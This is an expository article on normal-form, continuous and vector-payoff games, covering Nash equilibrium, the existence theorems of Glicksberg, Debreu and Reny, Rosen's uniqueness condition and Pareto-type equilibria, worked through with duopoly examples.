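# Games with several payoffs per player and continuous strategy sets: definitions, equilibria and existence

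## Games, payoff vectors and continuous strategy sets

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose result for each participant also depends on what the others decide. Its basic model, the normal-form game, consists of a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. All players choose at once. In the simplest version every strategy set is finite and every payoff is a single number, but many situations fit neither condition. A firm deciding how much to produce chooses from a continuous range of quantities, and it may care about both profit and sales without having decided how to weigh one against the other. Allowing a continuous range of strategies leads to continuous games, and allowing several payoffs per player leads to vector games, also called multi-objective or multicriteria games. A game can have both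 features, in which case even "equilibrium" needs a careful definition.

### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

A finite normal-form game consists of a finite set N of n players and, for each player i, a finite set Aᵢ of actions and a payoff function pᵢ. An action profile a = (a₁, …, aₙ) contains one action for each player, and pᵢ(a) is the number that player i receives under that profile. A two-player game can be written as a matrix. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the numbers from *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022). Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

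| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who simply picks an action plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions, so a pure strategy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one action. The players randomise independently. A profile of mixed strategies s = (s₁, …, sₙ) therefore produces the action profile a with probability s₁(a₁) · … · sₙ(aₙ), and player i's expected payoff is

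pᵢ(s) = Σₐ pᵢ(a) · s₁(a₁) · … · sₙ(aₙ),

where the sum runs over all action profiles. If the row player above tosses a fair coin between the two actions while the column player defects, the row player expects ½ · (−3) + ½ · (−2) = −2.5. The game in which players choose mixed strategies and receive expected payoffs is the mixed extension of the original game.

Here s₋ᵢ denotes the strategies of all players except i. A best reply to s₋ᵢ is a strategy that gives player i the highest expected payoff available against s₋ᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best reply to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is then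 a profile that counters itself, so the search for equilibria becomes a search for fixed points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, since defecting gives a payoff one unit higher whatever the other player does (0 against −1, or −2 against −3). Both would do better if both cooperated, but the definition of equilibrium considers only deviations by one player at a time. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, every pure choice loses to another, and the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option with probability one third. To check a mixed equilibrium, it is enough to consider pure deviations, because the expected payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so a player who has a profitable deviation also has a pure one.

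### A continuum of strategies

When strategy sets are infinite, the definition of a game needs some other structure in place of finiteness. *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (Röpke, Groenland and colleagues, 2023) defines a continuous game as one with a finite set of n players, where each player i has a nonempty compact metric space Sᵢ of pure strategies and a continuous payoff function vᵢ that maps each profile in S = S₁ × … × Sₙ to a real number. A metric space is a set with a distance between its points. Continuity means that a small enough change in the strategies changes the payoffs as little as one likes.

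Compactness takes the place of finiteness. In Euclidean space, whose points are lists of real numbers, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. (In a general metric space, a set is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence converging to a point of the set.) The interval from 0 to 6 with both endpoints is compact. Without the endpoint 6, a player whose payoff equals the number chosen has no best choice, because there is always a larger number still below 6. A continuous function on a nonempty compact set always reaches a highest value, so in a continuous game every player has a best reply to whatever the others do.

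A mixed strategy is now a Borel probability measure μᵢ on Sᵢ, that is, a consistent assignment of probabilities to the open subsets of Sᵢ and to all the sets that countable unions, intersections and complements build from them. On an interval it might spread its probability smoothly, or concentrate it on a few points, or do some of each. An integral replaces the sum in the expected payoff:

vᵢ(μ) = ∫ vᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ) dμ₁(s₁) ⋯ dμₙ(sₙ).

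The definitions of best reply and Nash equilibrium carry over unchanged. Glicksberg (1952) proved in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* that every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

Authors differ on what a "continuous game" requires. Glicksberg's strategy spaces are compact but need not have a metric, while *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) uses the term only for games with compact convex strategy sets in Euclidean space. The metric-space definition falls between these two in generality. It includes finite games, because setting the distance between any two different actions to 1 makes a finite set a compact metric space on which every function is continuous.

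### Payoffs with several components

Game theorists began studying vector payoffs in the 1950s. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied repeated two-player games with such payoffs. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, describes the question as whether one player can force the average payoff vector towards a chosen set. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, asked about equilibria instead. The journal version by Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, explains that the problem came from Rigby's operations research group, which had modelled a combat situation in which each pair of plans produced both a delay and losses to the moving force, but could find no exchange ratio between delay and losses.

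The group solved the game under several rather arbitrary weightings of delay against losses, but Rigby thought this was an unsatisfactory workaround. A vector game keeps delay and losses as separate components of the payoff.

A multi-objective normal-form game, or MONFG, is a finite normal-form game in which the payoff function pᵢ returns a vector of d real numbers, one per objective. With d = 1 it is an ordinary game. Röpke and colleagues illustrate the definition in their 2022 paper with a small game in which each player has two objectives and the two players' vectors always add up to (1, 1). It is therefore enough to list what the row player receives:

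| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **B** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

If the row player chooses B and the column player chooses A, the row player receives (1, 0) and the column player receives (0, 1). Expected payoffs are computed component by component. When the row player chooses A with probability x and the column player chooses A with probability y, the row player's expected vector is (y, x) and the column player's is (1 − y, 1 − x). So each player controls one of their two components, and the opponent controls the other.

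Averaging vectors in this way assumes, as Shapley stated explicitly, that a player regards a lottery over vectors as equivalent to receiving the average vector for certain. An even chance of (0, 2) or (2, 0) then counts as (1, 1). This assumption suits a player who repeats the game many times and cares about long-run totals, but it fits much less well if the player needs some of both objectives every time. Once the player's utility function over vectors is known, applying it to the average vector and averaging the utilities of the individual vectors can give different results.

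A continuous vector game combines the two extensions. It has a finite set of players, and each player i has a nonempty compact metric space Sᵢ of strategies and a continuous function vᵢ from S to ℝᵈ, the space of vectors with d components. Continuity of vᵢ means that each component is continuous.

| | One payoff per player | A vector of payoffs per player |
|---|---|---|
| **Finite strategy sets** | finite normal-form game | MONFG |
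| **Compact metric strategy sets** | continuous game | continuous vector game |

The bottom right cell contains the other three as special cases, along with the mixed extension of every MONFG. The mixed strategies over k + 1 actions form a k-dimensional simplex, such as a line segment for two actions or a triangle for three. This simplex is compact, and the expected payoff vector varies continuously with the probabilities. *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) covers a still wider class, in which players may have different numbers of objectives and the strategies available to one player may depend on what the others choose.

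### Two firms with two objectives

Two firms sell the same product. Each firm i chooses an output qᵢ between 0 and 6, both firms choose at once, and the market price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. Producing a unit costs 3. Firm i's revenue is price times output, qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂), and subtracting the cost 3qᵢ leaves a profit of qᵢ(9 − q₁ − q₂). Each firm cares about both:

vᵢ(q₁, q₂) = ( qᵢ(9 − q₁ − q₂), qᵢ(12 − q₁ − q₂) ).

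This is a continuous vector game with S₁ = S₂ = [0, 6] and d = 2. The upper limit of 6 keeps the price from falling below zero.

With profit as the only objective, this would be a standard Cournot duopoly, in which two firms compete by choosing quantities. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) studies a duopoly with the same two objectives and attributes the interest in profit to a firm's owners and the interest in revenue to its managers. Rtischev's *Strategic commitment to pursue a goal other than profit* starts from the same kind of linear market, but its firms, unlike those here, each commit in advance to one performance measure, which leaves each player with a single payoff.

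### Comparing payoff vectors

Unlike numbers, two vectors cannot always be ranked. Shapley used two comparisons. A vector a *strictly dominates* b if a is larger in every component. It *dominates* b if a is at least as large in every component and larger in at least one. Strict domination implies domination, and when d = 1 both reduce to "greater than".

All the possibilities turn up in the duopoly. Fix the second firm's output at 2 and let the first firm consider four outputs:

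| q₁ | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |

Producing 4 gives higher profit and revenue than producing 2, so (12, 24) strictly dominates (10, 16). Producing 3 gives the same profit as producing 4 but less revenue, so (12, 24) dominates (12, 21), but not strictly. Neither of the vectors for outputs 4 and 5 dominates the other, because producing 5 brings one more unit of revenue but two fewer of profit. More generally, according to a review of Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, a firm interested in profits and sales may be unable to rank two outcomes when one figure rises and the other falls.

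The vector for output 5 is unranked against the vectors for 3 and 4, even though 4 dominates 3. "Unranked" therefore cannot mean "equally good", because 3 and 4 would then both tie with 5 and so with each other. The comparisons with 5 are unsettled because the firm has no rate at which to trade revenue for profit, and different rates would settle them differently.

The share of regions containing comparable payoff vectors shrinks quickly as the number of objectives grows. A vector with two components is a point in the plane. The points that dominate it lie above and to the right, the points it dominates lie below and to the left, and the points in the other two quarters of the plane are unranked against it. With d objectives there are 2ᵈ such regions, but still only two contain comparable points, so ten objectives give 2 comparable regions out of 1,024.

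A player with partial views about trade-offs can rank more pairs of payoff vectors. Deepan and colleagues express these views with a cone C, a set of vectors that contains every nonnegative multiple of its members. A vector b is at least as good as a when b − a lies in C. If C is the set of vectors with no negative component, this is componentwise comparison. Suppose a firm accepts any loss of revenue no greater than the accompanying gain in profit. In the table, moving from output 5 to output 4 changes its payoffs by (2, −1), which lies in its cone, so the firm prefers 4.

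Some payoff vectors cannot be ranked against each other, so "highest payoff" no longer identifies a best reply. One approach is to require only that no player can deviate to a payoff vector that dominates their current one. The weaker and stronger forms of domination give Pareto equilibrium and weak Pareto equilibrium, respectively. Another approach is to rank the vectors with the player's utility function, if it is known.

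### Convexity and concavity

Whether equilibria exist, and in pure or only in mixed strategies, depends largely on the shapes of strategy sets and payoff functions.

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A solid disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a segment across the hole leaves the ring. The interval [0, 6] is convex. If the firms could produce only whole units, the set would instead be {0, 1, …, 6}, which is not convex.

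A function f on a convex set is concave if its graph never dips below the line segment joining any two of its points, that is, if f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y) for all points x and y and every t between 0 and 1. Quasi-concavity is weaker and requires only that f(tx + (1 − t)y) be at least the smaller of f(x) and f(y). A bell curve is quasi-concave but not concave, because its tails sag below the line segment joining two points on them. A curve with two humps is neither concave nor quasi-concave. Equivalently, f is quasi-concave if, for every height c, the points where f is at least c form a convex set. This form is useful for best replies because it implies that the strategies giving a player the highest payoff also form a convex set.

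Concavity has an advantage over quasi-concavity when a player has several objectives, because a sum of concave functions with nonnegative weights is also concave. A weighted sum of quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave. For example, adding two bell curves whose peaks are far apart produces a curve with two humps.

In the duopoly, each firm's profit and revenue are concave in its own output qᵢ when the rival's output is fixed, because both are quadratic in qᵢ with coefficient −1 on qᵢ². Neither is concave in the two outputs jointly, but this is not needed, because a firm choosing a reply changes only its own output.

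## Equilibrium with continuous strategies and a single payoff

Suppose the two firms in the duopoly care only about profit. Firm 1's profit q₁(9 − q₁ − q₂) is highest at q₁ = (9 − q₂)/2, and firm 2's is highest at q₂ = (9 − q₁)/2. Both equations hold only at q₁ = q₂ = 3, where each firm earns 9, so this is the only pure equilibrium. In most continuous games the best replies are harder to find, and it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists. Two theorems from 1952 give conditions under which one does.

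- *Glicksberg's theorem.* Every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies.
- *The Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem.* If each strategy set is also convex, and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy, the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

Debreu proved the pure-strategy result for strategy sets in Euclidean space. Fan and Glicksberg separately extended the fixed-point theorem behind it to infinite-dimensional spaces.

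### Kakutani's fixed-point theorem

A player may have several best replies, so the proof uses a correspondence, a rule F that assigns to each point x a set F(x). A fixed point of F is a point x that belongs to F(x). By Kakutani's theorem, a correspondence F on a nonempty, compact and convex set K in Euclidean space has a fixed point if each F(x) is a nonempty convex subset of K and F has a closed graph. A closed graph means that if points xᵐ converge to x, and points yᵐ in F(xᵐ) converge to y, then y belongs to F(x).

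Even on an interval, F may have no fixed point if the sets F(x) are not all convex. On [0, 1], let F(x) be {1} when x is below ½, {0} when x is above ½, and {0, 1} at ½ itself. The graph is closed and every F(x) is nonempty, but there is no fixed point, because the graph jumps from above the diagonal to below it at ½. If F(½) is the whole interval [0, 1] instead, then ½ is a fixed point.

Debreu (1975) traces the theorem to a lemma that von Neumann published in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Kakutani turned it into a fixed-point theorem in 1941, and Nash was the first to apply it to a problem of social equilibrium.

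### Why a pure equilibrium exists

Let Bᵢ(s₋ᵢ) be the set of player i's best replies to s₋ᵢ, and let B(s) = B₁(s₋₁) × … × Bₙ(s₋ₙ). A profile s is an equilibrium exactly when s ∈ B(s), so an equilibrium exists if Kakutani's theorem applies to B. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, identify the assumption behind each step.

1. The set of profiles S is nonempty, compact and convex, because each Sᵢ is.
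2. Every player always has a best reply, because Sᵢ is compact and vᵢ is continuous.
3. Each set of best replies is convex, because Sᵢ is convex and vᵢ is quasi-concave in player i's strategy.
4. The graph of B is closed. Suppose that profiles sᵐ converge to s, and that best replies bᵐ to sᵐ₋ᵢ converge to b. For any alternative strategy c, vᵢ(bᵐ, sᵐ₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(c, sᵐ₋ᵢ). Because vᵢ is continuous in all the strategies together, the inequality still holds in the limit: vᵢ(b, s₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(c, s₋ᵢ). So b is a best reply to s₋ᵢ.

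Kakutani's theorem now gives a profile s in B(s), which is a pure equilibrium.

### From pure to mixed strategies

The same argument proves Glicksberg's theorem if we treat each mixed strategy as a point in a larger strategy set. In a finite game, the pure-strategy theorem applies directly, because the simplex of mixed strategies is compact and convex, and the expected payoff is continuous and linear in a player's own probabilities. Nash's existence theorem for finite games is therefore a special case.

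For a continuous game, let Mᵢ be the set of player i's mixed strategies, which are the Borel probability measures on Sᵢ. This set is convex even if Sᵢ is not, because a weighted average of two probability measures is a probability measure. Player i's expected payoff is linear in μᵢ ∈ Mᵢ, and hence quasi-concave, even if vᵢ has several local maxima.

Compactness and continuity depend on what it means for measures to converge. The proof uses weak* convergence, in which μᵐ converges to μ when the integral of every continuous function under μᵐ converges to its integral under μ. For example, playing 1/m with probability 1 converges to playing 0 with probability 1 as m grows. It would not converge under a stricter notion that required the probability of every set to converge, because the set {0} has probability 0 for every m but probability 1 in the weak* limit.

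Mᵢ is compact under weak* convergence, and expected payoffs are continuous. If vᵢ is a product of continuous functions, each depending on one player's strategy, its expectation is the product of their integrals, and each integral converges when the mixed strategies converge. Sums of such products uniformly approximate every continuous function on S, so the expected payoff is continuous for every continuous vᵢ.

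Kakutani's theorem covers only Euclidean space, but Mᵢ usually lies in an infinite-dimensional space. Glicksberg dealt with this by approximation. By compactness, for any small tolerance, the set contains finitely many points such that every point of the set is within the tolerance of one of them. Their convex hull is finite-dimensional. Glicksberg enlarged each F(x) by the tolerance and kept the part inside this hull. Kakutani's theorem then gives a point x within the tolerance of F(x). As the tolerance shrinks to zero, these approximate fixed points have an accumulation point by compactness, and because F has a closed graph, that point is an exact fixed point.

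Nash's theorem for finite games is also enough to prove existence. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny, 2020) gives the argument for a wider class of games, and it is especially short for continuous ones. Suppose a continuous game has no mixed equilibrium. Then at every mixed profile some player has a profitable deviation, and by continuity that deviation remains profitable at all nearby profiles. By compactness, finitely many such neighbourhoods cover all the profiles, so a finite list of deviations contains a profitable one for every profile. Let each player choose only from their own deviations on the list. This finite game has a mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem, which is also a mixed profile of the original game. No deviation on the list is profitable there, which contradicts the fact that the list contains a profitable deviation for every profile.

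### A game with only a mixed equilibrium

Player 1 chooses a number x in [0, 1], and player 2 chooses a number y in [0, 1]. Player 1 receives (x − y)² and player 2 receives −(x − y)², so player 1 wants the numbers far apart and player 2 wants them close together. The payoffs always add up to zero, so the game is zero-sum.

Player 2's best reply to x is y = x. Player 1's best reply is 1 when y is below ½, 0 when y is above ½, and either 0 or 1 when y = ½. A pure equilibrium would require x = y, but player 1 would then gain by moving away from y, so no pure equilibrium exists. Every assumption of the pure-strategy theorem holds except quasi-concavity of player 1's payoff. Against y = ½, both endpoints give player 1 a payoff of ¼ and the midpoint gives 0. Player 1's set of best replies to y = ½ is therefore not convex, so Kakutani's theorem does not guarantee a fixed point.

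Suppose player 1's mixed strategy in an equilibrium has mean p and variance σ². Player 2's expected loss from choosing y is σ² + (y − p)², which is smallest only at y = p, so player 2 plays the pure strategy p. If p were below ½, player 1 would always choose 1, so the mean would be 1, a contradiction. Similarly, p cannot be above ½, because player 1 would then always choose 0. Hence p = ½. Player 1's only best replies to ½ are 0 and 1, and they average to ½ only if player 1 chooses each with probability ½.

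Player 1's expected payoff is ¼, which is the value of the game: player 1 can guarantee at least this much, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more. By playing 0 and 1 with equal probability, player 1 gets ½y² + ½(1 − y)² = ¼ + (y − ½)², which is at least ¼ for every y. By playing ½, player 2 limits player 1 to (x − ½)², which is at most ¼ for every x. Glicksberg's theorem implies that every zero-sum continuous game has a value in this sense.

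### When compactness or continuity fails

Two players each name a whole number. The higher number wins a payoff of 1, the lower gets 0, and a tie gives each player ½. With a distance of 1 between any two different numbers, every payoff function is continuous, so the only missing assumption is compactness. The game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. Whatever mixed strategy the opponent uses, a player can win with probability as close to 1 as they like by naming a high enough number. At an equilibrium both players would therefore have an expected payoff of 1, but their payoffs always add up to 1.

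Jumps in the payoffs can prevent a pure equilibrium from existing even when the strategy sets are compact. In a zero-sum game that Sion published in 1958, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from [0, 1]. Player 1 receives 1 if x = 0 and y ≤ ½, or if x = 1 and y > ½, and receives 0 otherwise. Each player's payoff is quasi-concave in their own strategy. No pure equilibrium exists, because player 1 can always get 1 by replying to y, and player 2 can always hold player 1 to 0 by replying to x. The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 chooses ½ or 1 with equal probability, and player 1's expected payoff is ½.

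Sion and Wolfe had found a worse case in 1957. Both players again choose from [0, 1], and player 1 receives

- −1 if x < y < x + ½,
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½,
- 1 otherwise.

Player 2 receives the negative of this. Player 2 therefore wants to choose a number above player 1's, but by less than ½.

Player 1 can guarantee ⅓ by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with probability ⅓ each. No mixed strategy guarantees more. If player 1 chooses a number below ½ with probability at most ⅓, player 2 can reply with 1. Player 1 then wins only with numbers below ½, so the expected payoff is at most ⅓. If player 1 chooses a number below ½ with probability greater than ⅓, player 2 can choose a y slightly below ½ such that player 1's number is still below y with probability greater than ⅓. Player 1 then loses with probability greater than ⅓, and the expected payoff is below ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓.

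Player 2 can hold player 1 to 3/7 by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. No mixed strategy of player 2 does better:

- If player 2 chooses 1 with probability at most 4/7, player 1 gets at least 3/7 by choosing 1, since this wins against every smaller number and ties with 1.
- If player 2 chooses 1 with probability greater than 4/7, and numbers strictly between 0 and ½ with probability at most 1/7, player 1 gets more than 3/7 by choosing 0.
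- If both probabilities exceed these limits, player 1 can choose a number just below ½. This wins with probability greater than 5/7 and so gives more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

The game has no equilibrium, because player 1's expected payoff there would have to be both at most ⅓ and at least 3/7. An approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, exists only if ε is at least 1/21, half the gap between ⅓ and 3/7. The game would have a value if player 1 received 1 on both lines where the payoff is now 0, or −1 on both.

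### Equilibria with discontinuous payoffs

Many economic games have jumps of this kind, since a slightly lower price can win the whole market and a slightly higher bid can win an auction. Economists therefore looked for conditions weaker than continuity, some of which use semicontinuity. A function is upper semicontinuous if its value at a limit point is never below the values it approaches, so it can jump up at the limit but not down. A lower semicontinuous function can jump down but not up.

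Dasgupta and Maskin published two existence theorems in 1986. Their pure-strategy theorem still assumes compact convex strategy sets in Euclidean space and quasi-concave payoffs. Instead of continuity, it requires each payoff to be upper semicontinuous and the highest payoff a player can reach against s₋ᵢ to be lower semicontinuous in s₋ᵢ. The best replies then still satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

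Their mixed-strategy theorem has been more useful in economics, and it drops quasi-concavity. As Reny summarises it, the theorem makes three assumptions about bounded payoffs on compact convex sets:

- A player who replaces a pure strategy with a random draw from a small enough region around it loses almost nothing, whatever the others do.
- Payoffs jump only along finitely many diagonals, such as the line where two prices are equal.
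- The sum of all players' payoffs is upper semicontinuous.

A player who randomises smoothly lands on any diagonal with probability zero, so small changes by the others no longer make that player's expected payoff jump. The condition on the sum suits games in which a jump moves customers from one firm to another, since one firm's loss is then the other's gain. Dasgupta and Maskin also showed that when these games are approximated on increasingly fine finite grids, any limit of the finite games' mixed equilibria is an equilibrium of the original game.

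The Sion–Wolfe game has constant-sum payoffs that jump only along two diagonals, but it violates the assumption about small random draws. When both players choose 1, player 1 receives 0, but if player 1 switched to any slightly smaller number, the payoff would drop to −1.

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) replaces semicontinuity with a condition on profitable deviations, called better-reply security. A player can *secure* a payoff at a profile if some strategy yields at least that much even when the others deviate slightly. A game is better-reply secure if the following holds at every profile s that is not an equilibrium: for any payoff vector that the players' payoffs approach along some sequence of profiles converging to s, some player can secure strictly more at s than their component of that vector. With compact convex strategy sets and quasi-concave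 payoffs, every such game has a pure equilibrium. Games with continuous payoffs are always better-reply secure, because a deviation that is profitable at s is still profitable at nearby profiles.

Two simpler conditions together imply better-reply security. *Payoff security* means that at every profile each player can secure almost their current payoff. *Reciprocal upper semicontinuity* means that whenever one player's payoff drops at a limit, another player's payoff rises.

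Suppose the two firms of the duopoly set prices instead of outputs. The firm with the lower price p sells 12 − p units at a cost of 3 each, and firms with equal prices share the market. At a common price of 6, each earns 9, while a firm that cuts its price to 5.9 earns 17.69. Payoffs are therefore not upper semicontinuous, so the pure-strategy theorem of Dasgupta and Maskin does not apply. Reny's theorem applies because a firm with a positive profit can protect almost all of it by cutting its price slightly, any other firm can secure zero by charging 3, and the firms' total profit has no jumps, since it depends only on the lower price. At the equilibrium, both firms charge 3 and earn nothing.

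Neither payoff security nor reciprocal upper semicontinuity alone guarantees that a quasi-concave game has a pure equilibrium. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) gives a counterexample for each condition. Payoffs in both games take only the values 0, 1 and 2, so neither game has an approximate equilibrium for small ε either.

Some auctions are better-reply secure without being reciprocally upper semicontinuous. Reny describes two bidders with private values spread evenly between 1 and 3, where the higher bidder wins and pays their bid. If both bid 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2, and 1 when it is higher, each expects a payoff of 5/8 + 1/(8n). In the limit, both always bid 1, so low-value bidders tie with high-value ones and each bidder's expected payoff drops to ½. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails because both payoffs drop. But a bidder who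 always bids 9/8 can secure ¾, more than the 5/8 that the payoffs approach.

Reny's theorem also gives mixed equilibria when applied to the mixed extension, where quasi-concavity holds automatically but payoff security is hard to check. The Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure in pure strategies, but Carmona points out that its mixed extension is not, since otherwise the game would have a mixed equilibrium. In 2007, Monteiro and Page proposed a stricter test that involves only pure strategies. It requires that, for each of a player's strategies, one replacement secures almost the same payoff against every choice by the others. If a game passes this test and the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous, a mixed equilibrium exists.

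### Strategy sets that depend on the other players

Debreu's 1952 theorem is more general than the version above because it allows the strategies available to one player to depend on what the others choose. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a shopper whose budget depends on wages and prices. Arrow and Debreu used the general theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium.

The extra difficulty is in step 4 of the proof, where an alternative c that is available in the limit may not be available at the profiles leading up to it. Debreu therefore required every such c to be the limit of strategies that are available at those profiles. This property of the correspondence is called lower hemicontinuity or lower semicontinuity. It can be hard to verify when the constraints come from differential equations, as in energy market models that include the physical transport of gas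 or electricity.

Bongarti and Hintermüller (2025), in *Structure versus regularity of set-valued maps in convex generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, propose replacing it with a geometric condition. They state that an equilibrium exists if the correspondence from profiles to available strategies has a convex graph and at least one profile is feasible for everyone. As stated, this is too broad because it allows a player to have no available strategy at some profiles. Suppose player 1 chooses any number in [0, 1] and wants it to be as high as possible, while player 2 can choose from [0, 1] if player 1's number is at most ½ and has no available strategy otherwise. The graph is convex and many profiles are feasible, but player 1 always prefers 1, which leaves player 2 with no available strategy, so there is no equilibrium.

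When all players face one shared constraint, such as a limit on total output, an equilibrium exists if the feasible profiles form a nonempty compact convex set and each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own strategy. This also holds in infinite-dimensional spaces.

### Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium

None of these theorems limits the number of equilibria. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, gave a condition under which a game has only one equilibrium when each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy. Strict concavity in each player's own strategy does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, if two players choose x and y in [0, 1] and both receive −(x − y)², every profile with x = y is an equilibrium.

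Rosen's condition concerns how all the players' incentives change together. Assume differentiable payoffs and choose a positive weight rᵢ for each player. Let gᵢ(s) be rᵢ times the gradient of vᵢ with respect to player i's own strategy, so that it points in the direction in which player i's payoff rises fastest. Let g(s) list these vectors for all players. The payoffs are *diagonally strictly concave* if, for every two different profiles s and t,

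(t − s) · g(s) + (s − t) · g(t) > 0.

When each player's strategy set is fixed, the condition implies that the equilibrium is unique. Suppose s and t were two different equilibria. At s, no player gains by moving towards their strategy in t, so each player's part of (t − s) · g(s) is at most zero, and so is the whole product. Likewise, (s − t) · g(t) is at most zero. The sum of the two products is then at most zero, but the condition requires it to be positive.

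In the profit duopoly with equal weights, g(q) = (9 − 2q₁ − q₂, 9 − q₁ − 2q₂). If two output profiles differ by d₁ and d₂, the expression in Rosen's condition equals d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)², which is positive unless both differences are zero. So (3, 3) is the only pure equilibrium, which matches the direct calculation. In the game where both players receive −(x − y)², the gradients are zero whenever x = y, so the expression is zero for any two such profiles.

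With a shared constraint, a game can again have several equilibria. Suppose the two firms together can produce at most 4 units. Each firm would like to produce more than its share of that limit but cannot once the other's output is fixed, so every division of the 4 units is an equilibrium. Rosen singled out *normalised* equilibria, at which (t − s) · g(s) ≤ 0 for every jointly feasible profile t, including those that several players can reach only by moving together. There is exactly one normalised equilibrium for each choice of weights that makes the payoffs diagonally strictly concave. In this example, it is (2, 2) with equal weights and (3, 1) when firm 1's weight is doubled. Bongarti and Hintermüller extend this uniqueness result to strategies in infinite-dimensional spaces, such as production plans that vary over time, and interpret the weights as a way of selecting one equilibrium from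 many.

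## Equilibrium when payoffs are vectors: weak, Pareto, proper and ideal

When each firm in the duopoly maximises profit alone, the only pure equilibrium is (3, 3). A firm that also cares about revenue may not have a best reply. Against a rival output of 2, profit is highest at an output of 3.5 and revenue is highest at 5, so raising output from 3.5 to 5 increases revenue but lowers profit. We therefore have to decide which replies are good enough before we can define an equilibrium.

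### Four conditions on a reply

Hold the other players' strategies fixed, and let uₖ(x) be what player i receives in objective k from playing x. The strategy x is

- *weakly efficient* if no strategy y has uₖ(y) > uₖ(x) for every objective k;
- *efficient* if no strategy y has uₖ(y) ≥ uₖ(x) for every k and uₖ(y) > uₖ(x) for at least one k;
- *properly efficient* if it is efficient and there is a number L > 0 such that, whenever some y has uₖ(y) > uₖ(x), there is an objective l with uₗ(y) < uₗ(x) and uₖ(y) − uₖ(x) ≤ L · (uₗ(x) − uₗ(y));
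- *ideal* if uₖ(x) ≥ uₖ(y) for every strategy y and every k.

A profile is a *weak Pareto equilibrium* if each player's strategy is weakly efficient against the others' strategies. It is a *Pareto equilibrium* if each strategy is efficient against the others, a *proper Pareto equilibrium* if each is properly efficient, and an *ideal equilibrium* if each is ideal.

Efficiency requires only that any gain in one objective come with a loss in another, however small. Proper efficiency also requires a loss in some other objective of at least 1/L times the gain, with the same L for every alternative strategy and every objective.

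Shapley introduced the weak and Pareto forms in 1956, calling them "weak" and "strong" equilibrium points. He defined them for zero-sum matrix games in which one player wants to raise every component of the payoff and the other wants to lower every component. Zhao (1991), in *The Equilibria of a Multiple Objective Game*, required replies to be properly efficient, a condition that Geoffrion had introduced in 1968 for optimisation with several objectives. The names vary between authors. Zhao calls a proper Pareto equilibrium a Nash equilibrium, while De Marco and Morgan (2009), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution Equilibria*, call a Pareto equilibrium "Pareto-Nash".

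The four notions are nested:

ideal ⇒ proper Pareto ⇒ Pareto ⇒ weak Pareto.

An ideal strategy is properly efficient because no deviation from it raises any objective, so there is no gain for L to limit. An efficient strategy is weakly efficient because a deviation that raised every objective would dominate it. With a single objective, all four notions reduce to Nash equilibrium.

The converse implications hold in some cases. If a player has only finitely many strategies, every efficient one is properly efficient, because there are finitely many ratios of gain to loss and L can be the largest of them. If a player has an ideal reply, all of that player's efficient replies are ideal, because an ideal reply dominates any reply with a different payoff vector.

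### Objectives that a player cannot influence

Suppose a single player chooses x from [0, 1] and receives (x, 0). The second component is always 0, so no deviation raises both components and every x is weakly efficient. Only x = 1 is efficient, and it is also ideal.

The same thing happens in the two-action game from Röpke and colleagues, where each player controls only one of their two payoff components. Every pair of mixed strategies is a weak Pareto equilibrium. In the only Pareto equilibrium, the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B, and each maximizes the component they control. Weak Pareto equilibrium therefore doesn't restrict a player's strategy at all if the player can't affect at least one of their own objectives.

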